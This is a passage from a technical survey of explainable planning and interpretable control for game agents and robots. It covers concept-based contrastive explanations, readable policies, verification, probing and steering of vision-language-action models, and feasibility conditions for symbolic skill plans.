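where H is the set of remaining candidates and C(s) is the set of concepts true in s. An action can't succeed without its preconditions, so a concept missing from a successful state can't be one of them. States where a fails leave H unchanged, because something else may have been missing.

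The paper's example is an altered version of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent plans to jump over the skull on its way to the key, and someone asks why it doesn't just walk left. In the simulator that step fails. Take a vocabulary of four concepts (skull on left, skull on right, on ladder, on rope) and their negations. At the moment of failure the skull is on the left and the figure stands on the floor, so four of the eight are false and become candidates. Three sampled states then settle the matter:

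| Sampled state | Does moving left work? | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|---|
| (before sampling) | | skull not on left, skull on right, on ladder, on rope |
| On the floor, already past the skull | yes | skull not on left, skull on right |
| Halfway down a ladder | no | skull not on left, skull on right |
| On the middle platform, no skull nearby | yes | skull not on left |

The system answers that moving left failed because the action requires that there be no skull on the left. It reports only one unmet precondition even when there are several, because research on explanation suggests that people want a selective answer.

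### When the vocabulary is too small

If "skull on left" and its negation are removed from the vocabulary, the search starts with three candidates. The first sampled state leaves only "skull on right", and the last state eliminates that too. The empty set shows that the person's concepts can't explain the failure, and few explanation methods can detect that they have no answer. The system can then ask for more concepts, perhaps after highlighting the part of the screen that seems to matter.

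This warning depends on which states are sampled, though. If the search had stopped after the first state, its explanation would have been that moving left failed because the skull was not on the right. The set can also become empty if, for example, a door opens with either a key or a crowbar, because each is missing from some successful states and both are removed. The system can fix this by forming a compound concept, "key or crowbar", from the classifiers it already has.

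Kambhampati and colleagues treat expanding the vocabulary as part of explanation. They extend model reconciliation to "vocabulary reconciliation", in which the person and the machine also agree on which concepts exist and what they cover. A machine that outplays people may use distinctions for which nobody has a word, and it would have to teach those concepts before it could explain anything. People also differ in which explanations work for them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Soni (2024) that sorts users into types on this basis and must then infer each new user's type. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) presents a method that observes and queries an agent when users' concepts are too imprecise to express its abilities directly.

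### Explaining why an alternative costs more

For a foil that works but costs too much, Sreedharan and colleagues define an abstract cost function:

C_abs({c₁, …, c_k}, a) = the lowest cost of action a in any state where c₁, …, c_k all hold.

The skull example gives the player an attack move that the original game doesn't have. The agent's whole plan costs 20, and the explanation for not attacking is that an attack costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left.

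Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, illustrates the search. In one variant, a push costs 10 from a pink cell and 1 from anywhere else. Suppose the system samples two pushes from pink cells and two from ordinary cells, and one push in each pair has a wall on the player's left. The lowest cost with "on pink cell" true is 10, while the lowest with "wall on left" true is 1, so only the first concept guarantees a high cost. If the agent's plan costs 12 and the foil has two pushes from pink cells and three ordinary moves, the foil costs at least 10 + 10 + 3 = 23, and the explanation is complete. If one concept per step doesn't bring the total above the plan's cost, the system allows two, then three, and if no combination is enough, it reports that the vocabulary is too small.

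The words "at least" rest on the sampled states. A cheap attack that the system never tried would make the claim false.

### How sure the system is

Both searches need a measure of confidence, because samples are limited and classifiers make mistakes. Let q be the current probability that a concept is a precondition of a, and let p be the share of all states in which the concept holds. If a works in a new state where the concept is present, the probability rises to

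q′ = q / (q + p(1 − q)).

A true precondition is present every time action a works, whereas an irrelevant concept is present with its usual frequency p. The presence of a very common concept is therefore weak evidence that it is a precondition. If q starts at 0.5, one success raises it to 0.83 for a concept that holds in 20 per cent of states, but only to 0.5025 for one that holds in 99 per cent. Even ten successes raise the latter to only about 0.52.

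Classifier errors matter most when they remove the correct precondition. In early runs with the simple search, some classifiers missed a concept that was present, so the system discarded the correct precondition and ended with an empty set, which wrongly indicated a problem with the vocabulary. In the revised search, a negative reading only lowers the probability that a concept is a precondition, and the search drops the concept when that probability falls below 0.01. If a classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time in either direction, one negative reading lowers the probability for a concept that holds in 99 per cent of states from 0.5 to about 0.34, and it can still recover.

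### Seven test cases

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and three in variants of Sokoban. For Montezuma's Revenge, they chose ten concepts per screen themselves. For Sokoban, they asked students who didn't know the research to play the game and list what seemed relevant. Six students gave 25 distinct concepts for a variant with a switch, and the researchers used 18. Seven students gave 38 for a variant with pink cells, and the researchers used 32. The classifiers' average accuracy was 99.72 per cent for Montezuma's Revenge, and 99.46 and 99.34 per cent for the two Sokoban variants.

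The search found the expected explanation in every case. For the two Sokoban tests about cost, its confidence was above 0.99. The results for Montezuma's Revenge were less comfortable:

| Alternative proposed | Missing precondition found | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Move right instead of jumping right | not on a rope | about 0.5 |
| Walk left over the edge instead of taking the ladder | not on the left ledge | about 0.5 |
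| Walk left instead of jumping over the skull | no skull on the left | about 0.5 |
| Move down instead of waiting (a later screen) | way down clear of the crab | 0.86 |

The main text gives 0.511 as the lowest value, but the appendix gives a mean of 0.5044 for the first three, so the two numbers can't describe the same runs. Either way, if the search began at even odds, its samples barely changed that value. The character is almost never on a rope, so each successful action adds very little support for "not on a rope". The search chose the right answers because it had eliminated every alternative after about 100 samples.

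Choosing an explanation by elimination is safe only if the right one is among the candidates, and in these tests it always was. The researchers didn't report a run in which they withheld the key concept to see whether the alarm went off. I'd expect trouble in such a run, because evidence rarely rules out a concept that is true almost everywhere. That concept could survive as the best remaining candidate when no candidate names the real cause.

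The seven cases therefore show that the search can pick a known answer out of a list, but they are little evidence of how it behaves without such a list.

### Whose reason is it?

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a symbolic model of this kind exists for any agent with a finite set of states and actions, but their proof gives every state its own concept. Such a model would be accurate but unreadable, so the readability has to come from the person's vocabulary. The model also needs to match only the region around the plan and the foil, and a precondition that holds there may not hold elsewhere.

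A more serious difficulty is that the method uses a model of the task to explain why one plan is better than another, and never examines how the agent chose. In all seven tests, the researchers produced the plans and the foils by playing the games themselves, with no learned controller involved. The explanation about the skull is true, but it would be the same whether a network jumps because it detects the skull or jumps at that spot every time, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do once the skull is gone. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that their explanations are sound only if the agent reasons correctly over its own model, and that otherwise they may lead people to trust the agent when they shouldn't.

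This is part of a wider dispute about after-the-fact explanation. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote Cynthia Rudin's objection that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original model unnecessary. They also cite an experiment in which explanation methods gave reassuring results for untrained networks. They reply that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that an approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how a system's output will change. That defence works for explanations that track the system's behaviour, but the skull explanation tracks the game's behaviour, so it helps a person play the game more than predict the agent.

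The confidence value addresses a narrower worry, that the system might confirm whatever concepts the person supplied. Sreedharan and colleagues checked one of its assumptions in the Sokoban variant with a switch, and found that irrelevant concepts were about as common in states where an action worked as elsewhere, with a largest difference of 0.018. Their calculations also treated concepts as independent, although many of the students' concepts overlapped or meant the same thing. A cautious threshold can also suppress correct answers. In Montezuma's Revenge, any cut-off above 0.6 would have suppressed three of the four.

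Defenders of the first view can reply that a plan which causes the behaviour, as in SDRL, does not need to be fitted to it. This is an advantage, but it applies only to the choice of skill. The operators are models of what the skills do, and Zhuo and colleagues also fitted symbols to behaviour when they learned their operators from recordings.

The explanation algorithm might help there. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest applying it to whole skills, where the preconditions it finds would describe the initiation set. For UnlockDoor, the system could run the skill from many simulated positions and find that the robot has to face the lock squarely. That would correct the planner's operator as well as answer the user. This approach needs a simulator that models the lock accurately and a person who thought to include "facing the lock" as a concept.

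A newer method, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025), examines the policy directly instead of fitting a simpler model to it. For one decision by an agent, it searches the surrounding states exactly and reports the connected region of states in which the agent would act the same way, along with the smallest changes that would make it act differently. In the skull example, it could show whether the agent still jumps when the skull is somewhere else. The search works on discrete states that are already described by separate variables, so a robot with a camera would first need classifiers to produce those variables.

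Language models can easily produce explanations in human words, but the same research group has become wary of these explanations. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the text a model writes before its answer helps the model but need not mean anything to the reader, and that trust should come from checking the answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that the traces that worked best for training three of four models were the ones people rated hardest to interpret. They conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from these traces, which applies the 2021 argument to text. But Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that one-sided explanations written after the answer made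 people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

Even a correct stated reason may have played no part in the decision. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of a model's stated reasons that matched the correct label from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but the researchers caution that a match doesn't establish that the reason reflects the computation behind the decision. They looked for a reason in the network's internal activations before it had written anything, because later activations might only reflect the text it had already written.

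## The view that the learned controller itself must be opened

A person can have a correct plan, or a correct explanation of the task, and still have little idea how the arm will move, so some researchers want to examine the learned controller itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) point out that classical robots run on explicit models of motion and control, which large neural controllers lack, and ask how anyone could diagnose the neural controllers' failures.

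The case against relying on the planner starts from the fact that an operator describes the world only just before a skill starts and just after it stops. If OpenDoor takes the robot through the low-level states x₀, x₁, …, x_T, the preconditions concern x₀ and the effects concern x_T. A ten-second skill that issues 20 commands a second passes through about 200 states, and the operator describes only the first and the last.

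Suppose a glass of water stands on a shelf beside the door, and engineers have trained two controllers for OpenDoor. Controller A moves the robot's arm around the shelf. Controller B takes a shorter path, and the robot's elbow knocks the glass onto the floor.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic state before | AtDoor, HasKey, DoorUnlocked, DoorClosed | AtDoor, HasKey, DoorUnlocked, DoorClosed |
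| Symbolic state after | AtDoor, HasKey, DoorUnlocked | AtDoor, HasKey, DoorUnlocked |
| Stated effect achieved? | yes | yes |
| Glass | on the shelf | in pieces on the floor |

The planner's log contains only the first three rows, which are identical. The operator is accurate in both runs, so correcting errors in its stated effects wouldn't reveal the difference.

The symbolic description omits the broken glass for two separate reasons. The operator describes only the states before and after the action, while the collision happens between them, and the planner has no proposition for the glass. If the elbow had struck a bystander and moved on, the final state might contain no sign of the collision, however many propositions the planner had.

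*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case on a real robot arm, which was asked to pick up a mug full of coffee by its handle. The arm picked up the mug in all 50 trials, but in 86 per cent of them it gripped the rim, with one finger in the coffee. An operator with the effect "holding the mug" would have recorded 50 identical successes. Some planners check less often than once per skill. In its simulated tasks, the system in *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) checks whether it has reached the goal only after running the entire plan.

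### Policies that people can read

One proposal is to replace the neural controller with a decision tree, a short program, a list of logic rules or a set of equations. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers can train such a readable policy directly, or train a neural network and then fit a readable policy that imitates it.

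VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, takes the first route. A trained network labels game states with the actions it would take, and an algorithm fits a decision tree to those labels. The tree then plays the game, the network labels the new states the tree reaches, and the algorithm fits the tree again. States where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight. A tree for the door robot might check whether the gripper is more than five centimetres to the left of the handle and, if so, move it right. Programmatic reinforcement learning does much the same with programs instead of trees. Researchers write a grammar of permitted programs, and a neural network guides the search for a good one.

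Kohler and colleagues warn that a tree often has to grow very deep to match a network, which makes it hard to read. Direct training gives simpler policies, but it can be unstable or depend on assumptions that designers build in. The field also has few tools for comparing different kinds of policies, such as a tree and a program.

NUDGE, from Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, produces weighted logic rules. One of its test games, GetOut, closely resembles the running example, since the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One rule amounts to this:

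```
go right ← the agent does not have the key, the key is to the agent's right
```

The search starts with a simple rule for each action and adds one condition at a time. It scores each new rule R by how closely it agrees with a trained network:

score(R) = (1/N) Σₛ π_net(s) · π_R(s).

π_net(s) and π_R(s) list the probabilities that the network and the rule give to each action in state s. The dot product multiplies matching probabilities and adds the results. If the network gives "right" 0.8 and "jump" 0.2, and the rule gives them 0.9 and 0.1, that state contributes 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. N grows with how often the rule's conditions hold, so a vague rule doesn't score highest just by applying everywhere. The search keeps the best rules and extends them, and reinforcement learning then sets their weights.

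People can edit a policy like this. In a game where a fish eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones, the experimenters changed the rule so that colour, not size, determined what was safe to eat. They then replaced the policy's condition "is bigger" with "same colour". The edited agent scored 3.26 without retraining, against −0.37 for an unmodified neural agent. In a version of GetOut with five enemies instead of one, NUDGE scored 3.6 without any changes, and the neural agent scored −20.9.

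Readable rules would also help with the glass. If no rule in a controller mentions the glass, a reader can conclude that the controller ignores it and then check whether its path crosses the shelf. A reader can't conclude this from an operator that doesn't mention the glass, because the network behind it might still respond to the glass. This advantage is limited because NUDGE can use only the predicates that people supply, and its choices depend on the rules' numerical weights as well as their words. When the experimenters set every weight to 1, performance fell in all three of their logic-based games.

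*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes INSIGHT, a system that starts from screen images. It first learns to locate objects, using labels from existing image-segmentation and tracking models. A neural policy then plays the game while a second policy, made of equations over object coordinates, learns to match its choices. A penalty keeps the equations short by driving most coefficients towards zero. INSIGHT matched a neural agent on nine Atari games. In a driving simulator, it succeeded in 63 per cent of runs after five million training steps, compared with 49 per cent for the neural agent.

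Opening one of these policies, trained to play the table-tennis game Pong, showed that the agent's decision depended more on the position of the opponent's paddle than on the ball. Luo and colleagues suspect that the agent was exploiting an opponent that always plays the same way. A plan with the step "return the ball" would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the agent might struggle against a different opponent.

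Luo and colleagues write that symbolic policies "can be intricate for general users", and they use the language model GPT-4 to explain the equations. When they gave GPT-4 only the equations, it answered vaguely that the policy was complex, so they led it through the calculation in stages. Even then, it got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong, and one of the patterns it described was hard to confirm from the equations. So even the readable policy was given an after-the-fact explanation. A specialist can at least check that explanation against the equations that choose the action, which isn't possible with a neural policy.

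These results come from games and a driving simulator. For robot arms, the controllers of Shao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SymSkill*, come closer to being readable than most. Each one sets the gripper's velocity v with the equation

v = Σₖ γₖ(x) Aₖ (x − x*),

where x is the gripper's position and x* is the target. Each matrix Aₖ defines a simple pull towards the target, and γₖ(x) determines how strongly that pull counts at x. A similar rule controls orientation. An engineer can draw the whole controller as a field of arrows, and the one for putting an item in a pan blends only four pulls. From five minutes of demonstrations, a real arm learned 11 operators with a controller for each. But it received the positions of objects from a motion-capture system, so this controller doesn't replace a network that works from camera images.

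### Proving what a controller will do

Formal verification aims to prove that a controller behaves acceptably for every input in some set, where testing covers only a sample. For a controller f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the claim to prove is

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

Take a toy network that moves a gripper along a rail towards a handle. Its inputs are the gripper's position g and the handle's position h, both between 0 and 1, and it has two hidden units:

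u₁ = max(0, g − h), u₂ = max(0, h − g), speed = u₁ + u₂.

A certifier wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1. A quick method passes ranges through the network. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. This range is correct but too wide, because the method doesn't account for the two units never being active together. An exact method treats the cases separately. If g ≥ h, the speed is g − h, and if h > g, it is h − g. Both are at most 1, so two short arguments cover infinitely many inputs.

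Each hidden unit can double the number of cases, so 50 units allow more than 10¹⁵. Practical tools can rule out many of these early, but exact methods still suit small controllers better than networks with billions of parameters. Decision trees are easier to verify because each branch leads to a fixed action. Kohler and colleagues count this as a benefit of imitating a network with a tree.

A limit on speed doesn't protect the glass, though. To prove that the arm never touches it, the certifier needs a model of how the arm responds to each command and the position of the glass as an input, and the proof must cover the whole movement. If the controller works from a camera, the certifier also needs an exact description of the set of all images in which a glass stands on the shelf, and no formula for that set exists.

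Shao and colleagues restrict the matrices Aₖ during training to guarantee that the motion is stable, meaning that the equations lead to the target from any starting point. This is useful when someone bumps the arm. But the guarantee covers only where the motion ends, which an operator's effects already describe, so a stable path to the handle can still go through the glass.

### Looking inside vision-language-action models

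Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models, the type of network inside NS-VLA. The open-source OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, and π₀.₅, from the company Physical Intelligence, has about three billion. Nobody can read such a network as a list of rules, so researchers look for meaningful patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to movement.

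Häon and colleagues made the first attempt to steer these models from the inside. Many units in a network each add a fixed vector to the computation, and researchers can identify the words this vector would make more likely. Häon and colleagues selected groups of units linked to words like "fast" or "slow" and forced them to be active. In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's gripper move about 28 per cent further on average than the "slow" groups. OpenVLA outputs only movements, so some of the link between words and motion must have survived its training as a robot controller.

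Other researchers have looked for the planner's own vocabulary. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For activations h, a probe computes

ŷ = σ(Wh + b),

where W and b are learned and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Each number in ŷ estimates whether a statement such as on(bowl, plate) or grasped(bowl) is true. Accuracy was above 90 per cent in most of OpenVLA's layers. The researchers fed the predictions to a symbolic system that could flag contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on a plate and in a drawer.

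The high accuracy may be largely due to easy data. The probes were trained on five successful runs of each of ten tasks. Only two bowls changed places between tasks, and the robot always put a bowl on the same plate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the classification much easier. The training data also included no failed runs, where a monitor matters most.

Buurmeijer and colleagues use probes to change behaviour as well as observe it. Suppose a probe estimates some feature of the movement as ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b from the activations x, and the estimate is above the permitted maximum, ξ_max. The smallest correction to the activations is

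u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖².

Adding u to x changes the estimate by exactly ξ_max − ξ̂, which brings it down to the limit. The calculation guarantees the probe's estimate but not the arm's movement, so the researchers tested the method on a real robot running π₀.₅, with 50 trials per condition:

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified (%) | Reworded instruction (%) | Steered from inside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
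| Hold the coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 74 |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for the blender | 52 | 40 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48 | 62 | 100 |

These are large improvements, but 50 successes in 50 trials are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee safety. The method also needs labelled examples, so someone had to notice the finger in the coffee before a probe could be trained to prevent it.

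Sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels, rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose activity changes at key moments of a movement, such as a grasp or a release. Switching off the top-ranked features one at a time lowered OpenVLA's average success rate from 68 to 48.8 per cent, while switching off random ones left it at 68.7. In π₀.₅, switching off single features in the vision and language part made little difference, but switching off almost any highly ranked feature in the part that generates movements reduced success to nearly zero.

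Jin and colleagues strengthened a single feature in π₀.₅ in each of two bowl-placing tasks. The robot lifted the bowl an average of 6.1 centimetres higher in one task and 7.2 centimetres higher in the other, and it succeeded in every trial. These runs would look the same as normal ones in a planner's log, although a few centimetres could decide whether the bowl clears a glass. But one of the two features came from a random sample rather than the researchers' ranking, and they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Translating activations into features can also lose important information. When the researchers replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, success fell from 68 to 34.8 per cent even at the best layer they tried.

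Information inside a network doesn't always affect what the network does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that probes could identify the type of instruction a model had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when they told π₀.₅ not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. An auditor who relied on the probe alone might wrongly conclude that the robot obeys such instructions.

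To find out what drives the movement, Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π₀.₅ during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another. On a real arm, they also moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there. The recorded activations therefore seem to encode a place in the workspace rather than an object. Without the inserted activations, the robot went to the object's new position, so it doesn't normally ignore objects.

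These methods are still at an early stage. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why simple probes and steering can work, but it presents its experiments as a proof of concept and leaves open how to find a representation suited to both probing and steering. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), probes alone also don't provide a common set of features for comparing robot models.

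### What the planner's defenders can do

Engineers can reduce what a symbolic planner misses without opening the controller, for example by splitting OpenDoor into reaching for the handle, gripping it, turning it and pulling. The log would then have three more checkpoints, and a slipped grip would show up sooner. Shorter skills can also be easier to learn, as they were in Montezuma's Revenge, though Shao and colleagues note that very fine-grained operators are hard to learn reliably from little data. But with the same vocabulary, the planner would only check the same five propositions more often, and none of them is about the glass. If engineers kept splitting until each step was a single motor command, a reader would be back to reading the controller's raw output.

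SymSkill watches the skill while it runs. Besides preconditions and effects, its operators have maintenance conditions, which are predicates that must stay true throughout execution. PDDL has had a notation for such conditions since 2003, but SymSkill learns them from demonstrations:

maintain = the predicates that were true at every moment from the start of the skill until just before its end.

When the robot puts an item in a pan, for example, the gripper must keep hold of the item and the lid must stay on the dish rack. If the robot drops the item, the system replans and tries a slightly different grasp. HasKey would be a maintenance condition for UnlockDoor.

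Shao and colleagues tested SymSkill on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, with ten trials each. It succeeded in 85 per cent of trials with monitoring and 65 per cent without. The version without monitoring also lacked replanning and checks on effects, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from maintenance conditions. Most of the remaining failures were in pick-and-place tasks, where the arm sometimes hit a container that was too tall, such as a salad bowl. None of the conditions the researchers list for their real robot covers clearance between the arm and a container.

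SymSkill would probably miss the glass too. It builds its predicates from the relative positions of the gripper, the objects that people moved in the demonstrations, and the objects they moved those objects towards, so if nobody touched the glass, it has no predicate. SymSkill also assumes that the position of every "task-relevant" object is tracked, and someone has to realise that a glass on a shelf is relevant to opening a door.

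If the vocabulary did contain a predicate for an upright glass, SymSkill could learn to protect the glass without being told to, because the glass would have stayed upright in every demonstration. But the same learning rule also picks up coincidences. For example, the conditions for taking an item from a red plate include an item being on a white plate, only because this was true in all the demonstrations. A monitor also detects a violated condition only after the violation has happened, which is soon enough if the robot has dropped a banana and can pick it up, but too late if a glass has broken.

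Designers could also add propositions for side effects. With GlassUpright in the vocabulary and a working classifier for it, the two runs of OpenDoor would produce different records. If the operator for controller B also listed the loss of the glass as an effect, the planner could avoid that controller. But a vase in the hall and a cat asleep on the floor would each need their own proposition, and ten more propositions would raise the number of possible symbolic states from 32 to 32,768. A blanket condition, such as "nothing moves except the robot and the door", would cover the glass, the vase and the cat without naming them, but it would also stop the robot whenever a curtain moved. It would still not detect the finger in the coffee, since the mug moves as intended.

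Run-time limits act on the controller's commands, so engineers can apply them without understanding the network. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested limits on how high a simulated robot lifts an object, with a maximum of 10 centimetres in one test and a minimum of 20 in another. Action clipping, which directly changes the commanded motion to respect the limit, worked well in both tests, though the minimum required a four-centimetre safety margin because the arm can rise only a little in each control step. Another method, which generated up to 100 possible movements and chose one that met the limit, worked in fewer than 10 per cent of runs and took nearly seven times as long to compute as the normal controller. SymSkill uses a different kind of limit, treating other objects as ellipsoids and bending the arm's path around them.

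Either kind of limit could protect the glass if the system has the glass's location. But a height limit can't control whether the robot chooses a mug's handle or its rim, or a banana or a fork. Buurmeijer and colleagues influenced those choices by changing the network's activations, and suggest combining this steering with output filters that can guarantee limits on the robot's actions.

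## Do the stated preconditions and effects match what a skill does?

When the robot's elbow broke the glass, OpenDoor's operator was incomplete but correct, since the door did open. An operator can also be wrong about what it does mention. A skill may fail in states that satisfy its stated preconditions, or stop before its stated effects hold, and the planner will then produce plans that the robot can't carry out. Konidaris and colleagues worked out what information about a set of skills a planner needs to guarantee that a plan will run.

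### When a plan is certain to run

Even a robot that starts from one known state soon becomes hard to place exactly, because a skill doesn't always end in the same spot. The theory therefore deals in sets of states. The image of a skill o from a set X contains every state the robot might be in after running o from somewhere in X:

Im(X, o) = { s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X },

where P(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the skill ends in s′ when it starts in s.

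Take a plan o₁, …, oₙ, whose skills have the initiation sets I₁, …, Iₙ, and a robot that starts somewhere in a set Z₀. The plan is feasible if the robot is certain to be able to start every skill in it. The proof goes through the skills in order:

1. The robot is certain to be able to start o₁ only if every state in Z₀ lies in I₁.
2. After o₁, the robot is somewhere in Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), and it could be in any of those states.
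3. It is therefore certain to be able to start o₂ only if the whole of Z₁ lies in I₂. A single state outside I₂ makes the plan uncertain, however much the two sets overlap.
4. The same comparison repeats for each later skill.

So the plan is feasible if and only if

Zᵢ ⊆ Iᵢ₊₁ for every i from 0 to n − 1, where Zᵢ = Im(Zᵢ₋₁, oᵢ) for i ≥ 1.

The condition is both necessary and sufficient, so any other correct test must be equivalent to these comparisons. A goal can be treated as a final skill that can start only in goal states.

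A symbolic planner needs short names for these sets, so a skill can have a readable operator only if its results have some regularity. Konidaris and colleagues imagine a skill that takes each starting state to its own arbitrary end state. The only full description of this skill is an infinite list of pairs, so nobody could write its operator, even though the theorem still holds for it.

Many robot skills do have it, because they drive the robot towards a small target region from wherever it starts. Let Effect(o) be the set of all states in which the skill can end, from anywhere in its initiation set. An operator with one fixed list of effects uses this set in place of the image, which is safe under either of two conditions:

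- Under the strong subgoal condition, Im(X, o) = Effect(o) for every starting set X. Where the robot starts makes no difference to where it might end.
- Under the weak subgoal condition, the starting point may affect the result, but never in a way that changes whether another skill can run next.

In a simulated playroom, for example, one skill moves a hand to a button and stops within 0.05 units of it, to the left or right depending on which side the hand came from. The strong condition fails, but the weak one holds because the hand can press the button from either side.

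The skill "walk through the door you are facing" meets neither condition, because each door leads to a different room. The fix is to split the skill's initiation set by door and write one operator for each, so a reader may find several operators for a single controller. When a robot moves one object and leaves the rest alone, the same conditions apply only to the variables that the skill changes.

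If every skill meets the strong condition, the resulting model is sound, meaning that the states matching the predicted symbolic state are exactly those the robot could be in. If the skills meet only the weak condition, Konidaris and colleagues call the model "suitable". It correctly predicts which skills can run next, but its symbolic states may include positions the robot can't be in. That is enough for planning, but a person who wants to know where the hand is gets a less precise answer than the symbols appear to give.

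### A gap of two centimetres

Suppose the door is already unlocked, so the plan has two steps, GoToDoor and OpenDoor. GoToDoor stops with the gripper between 0 and 6 centimetres from the handle. OpenDoor works only within 4 centimetres. The classifier for AtDoor accepts any distance up to 10 centimetres, so AtDoor is true wherever GoToDoor stops.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Printed operators | GoToDoor adds AtDoor, and OpenDoor needs AtDoor | the plan is valid |
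| Feasibility theorem | is 0–6 cm inside 0–4 cm? | no, the plan is not certain to run |
| Probability, if every stopping distance is equally likely | 4 ÷ 6 | the plan works two times in three |

The printed plan therefore fails one time in three, and the symbolic state just before OpenDoor is the same in successful and failed runs.

Redefining AtDoor as "within 4 centimetres" corrects OpenDoor's precondition, but GoToDoor then fails to achieve its stated effect one time in three. This moves the error from one operator to another. To remove it, engineers have to change a skill, for example by training GoToDoor to stop closer. The stricter AtDoor does let the robot detect a bad stop and run GoToDoor again, which the planner would have no reason to do with the loose AtDoor. If each attempt gives a fresh stopping distance, the robot gets close enough within two attempts eight times in nine.

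Set comparisons can also reject plans that work. In the playroom, the moving skill stops the hand at exactly the distances from which the hand can press a button. When Konidaris and colleagues learned the sets from thousands of examples, the learned limit for pressing the green button was about 0.046 on one side instead of 0.05. A hand that stops at 0.048 can press the button, but a planner using the learned set would reject that plan. Learned boundaries are never exact, so the researchers replaced sets with probabilities.

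### Chances that multiply

In the probabilistic version, a distribution over states takes the place of each set of reachable states, and a classifier gives the probability that a skill can start in a given state. The chance of being able to run the whole plan is

P(plan) = ∏ⱼ ∫ P(s ∈ Iⱼ) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds.

Here Zⱼ₋₁ is the distribution over states after the first j − 1 skills, given that they all ran. Each factor is the probability that the next skill can start. The subgoal conditions still apply, but the weak one now requires that where a skill starts never changes the probability that any other skill can run next.

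Operators in this form can list several outcomes. Konidaris and colleagues let an agent run 4,000 randomly chosen skills in a platform game, and it learned that a jump to the left from a certain block lands on a ledge with probability 0.53 and on the floor with probability 0.47. It also estimated that pulling a handle works with probability 0.795, close to the true value of 0.8. An ordinary PDDL operator could list only one result for the jump, so a reader would not know that the other happens almost as often.

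If each skill succeeds 95 per cent of the time, regardless of what happened before, a seven-step plan succeeds about 70 per cent of the time (0.95⁷). At SDRL's 90 per cent threshold for a reliable skill, that could fall to 48 per cent, although the seven subtasks in SDRL's final plan succeeded every time. For a seven-step plan to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step must succeed about 99.3 per cent of the time. The shortest solution to the platform game has 42 steps, so it would work about one time in nine if each step succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

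These figures assume that failures are independent, which they often aren't. In the full plan with the locked door, UnlockDoor and OpenDoor both start from wherever GoToDoor stopped. Suppose both need the gripper within 4 centimetres and unlocking doesn't move it. Each skill then works from two-thirds of the stopping positions, and multiplying their success rates gives 44 per cent. But if UnlockDoor has worked, the gripper must be close enough for OpenDoor too, so the plan actually succeeds 67 per cent of the time. Now suppose that OpenDoor instead needs at least 2 centimetres of clearance. It still works from two-thirds of the positions, but only those between 2 and 4 centimetres suit both skills, so the plan succeeds 33 per cent of the time. The skills' separate success rates are the same in both cases, but the formula distinguishes the cases because each Zⱼ₋₁ depends on what the earlier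 steps did.

### Errors in the plan and errors in the controller

Baheri and Alm (2025), in *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer*, give bounds on how mistakes at the two levels add up. Their planner passes each operator as a subgoal to a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and a target. For a plan of K operators, the gap between this system's expected reward V and the best possible V* satisfies

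‖V − V*‖ ≤ (ε + Kδ) / (1 − γ) + Kη / (1 − γ)².

The first term covers the planner's errors. The chosen plan may cost up to ε more than the best symbolic plan, and the estimated cost of each operator may be off by up to δ. The second term covers the controller's error, which is at most η on any operator. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

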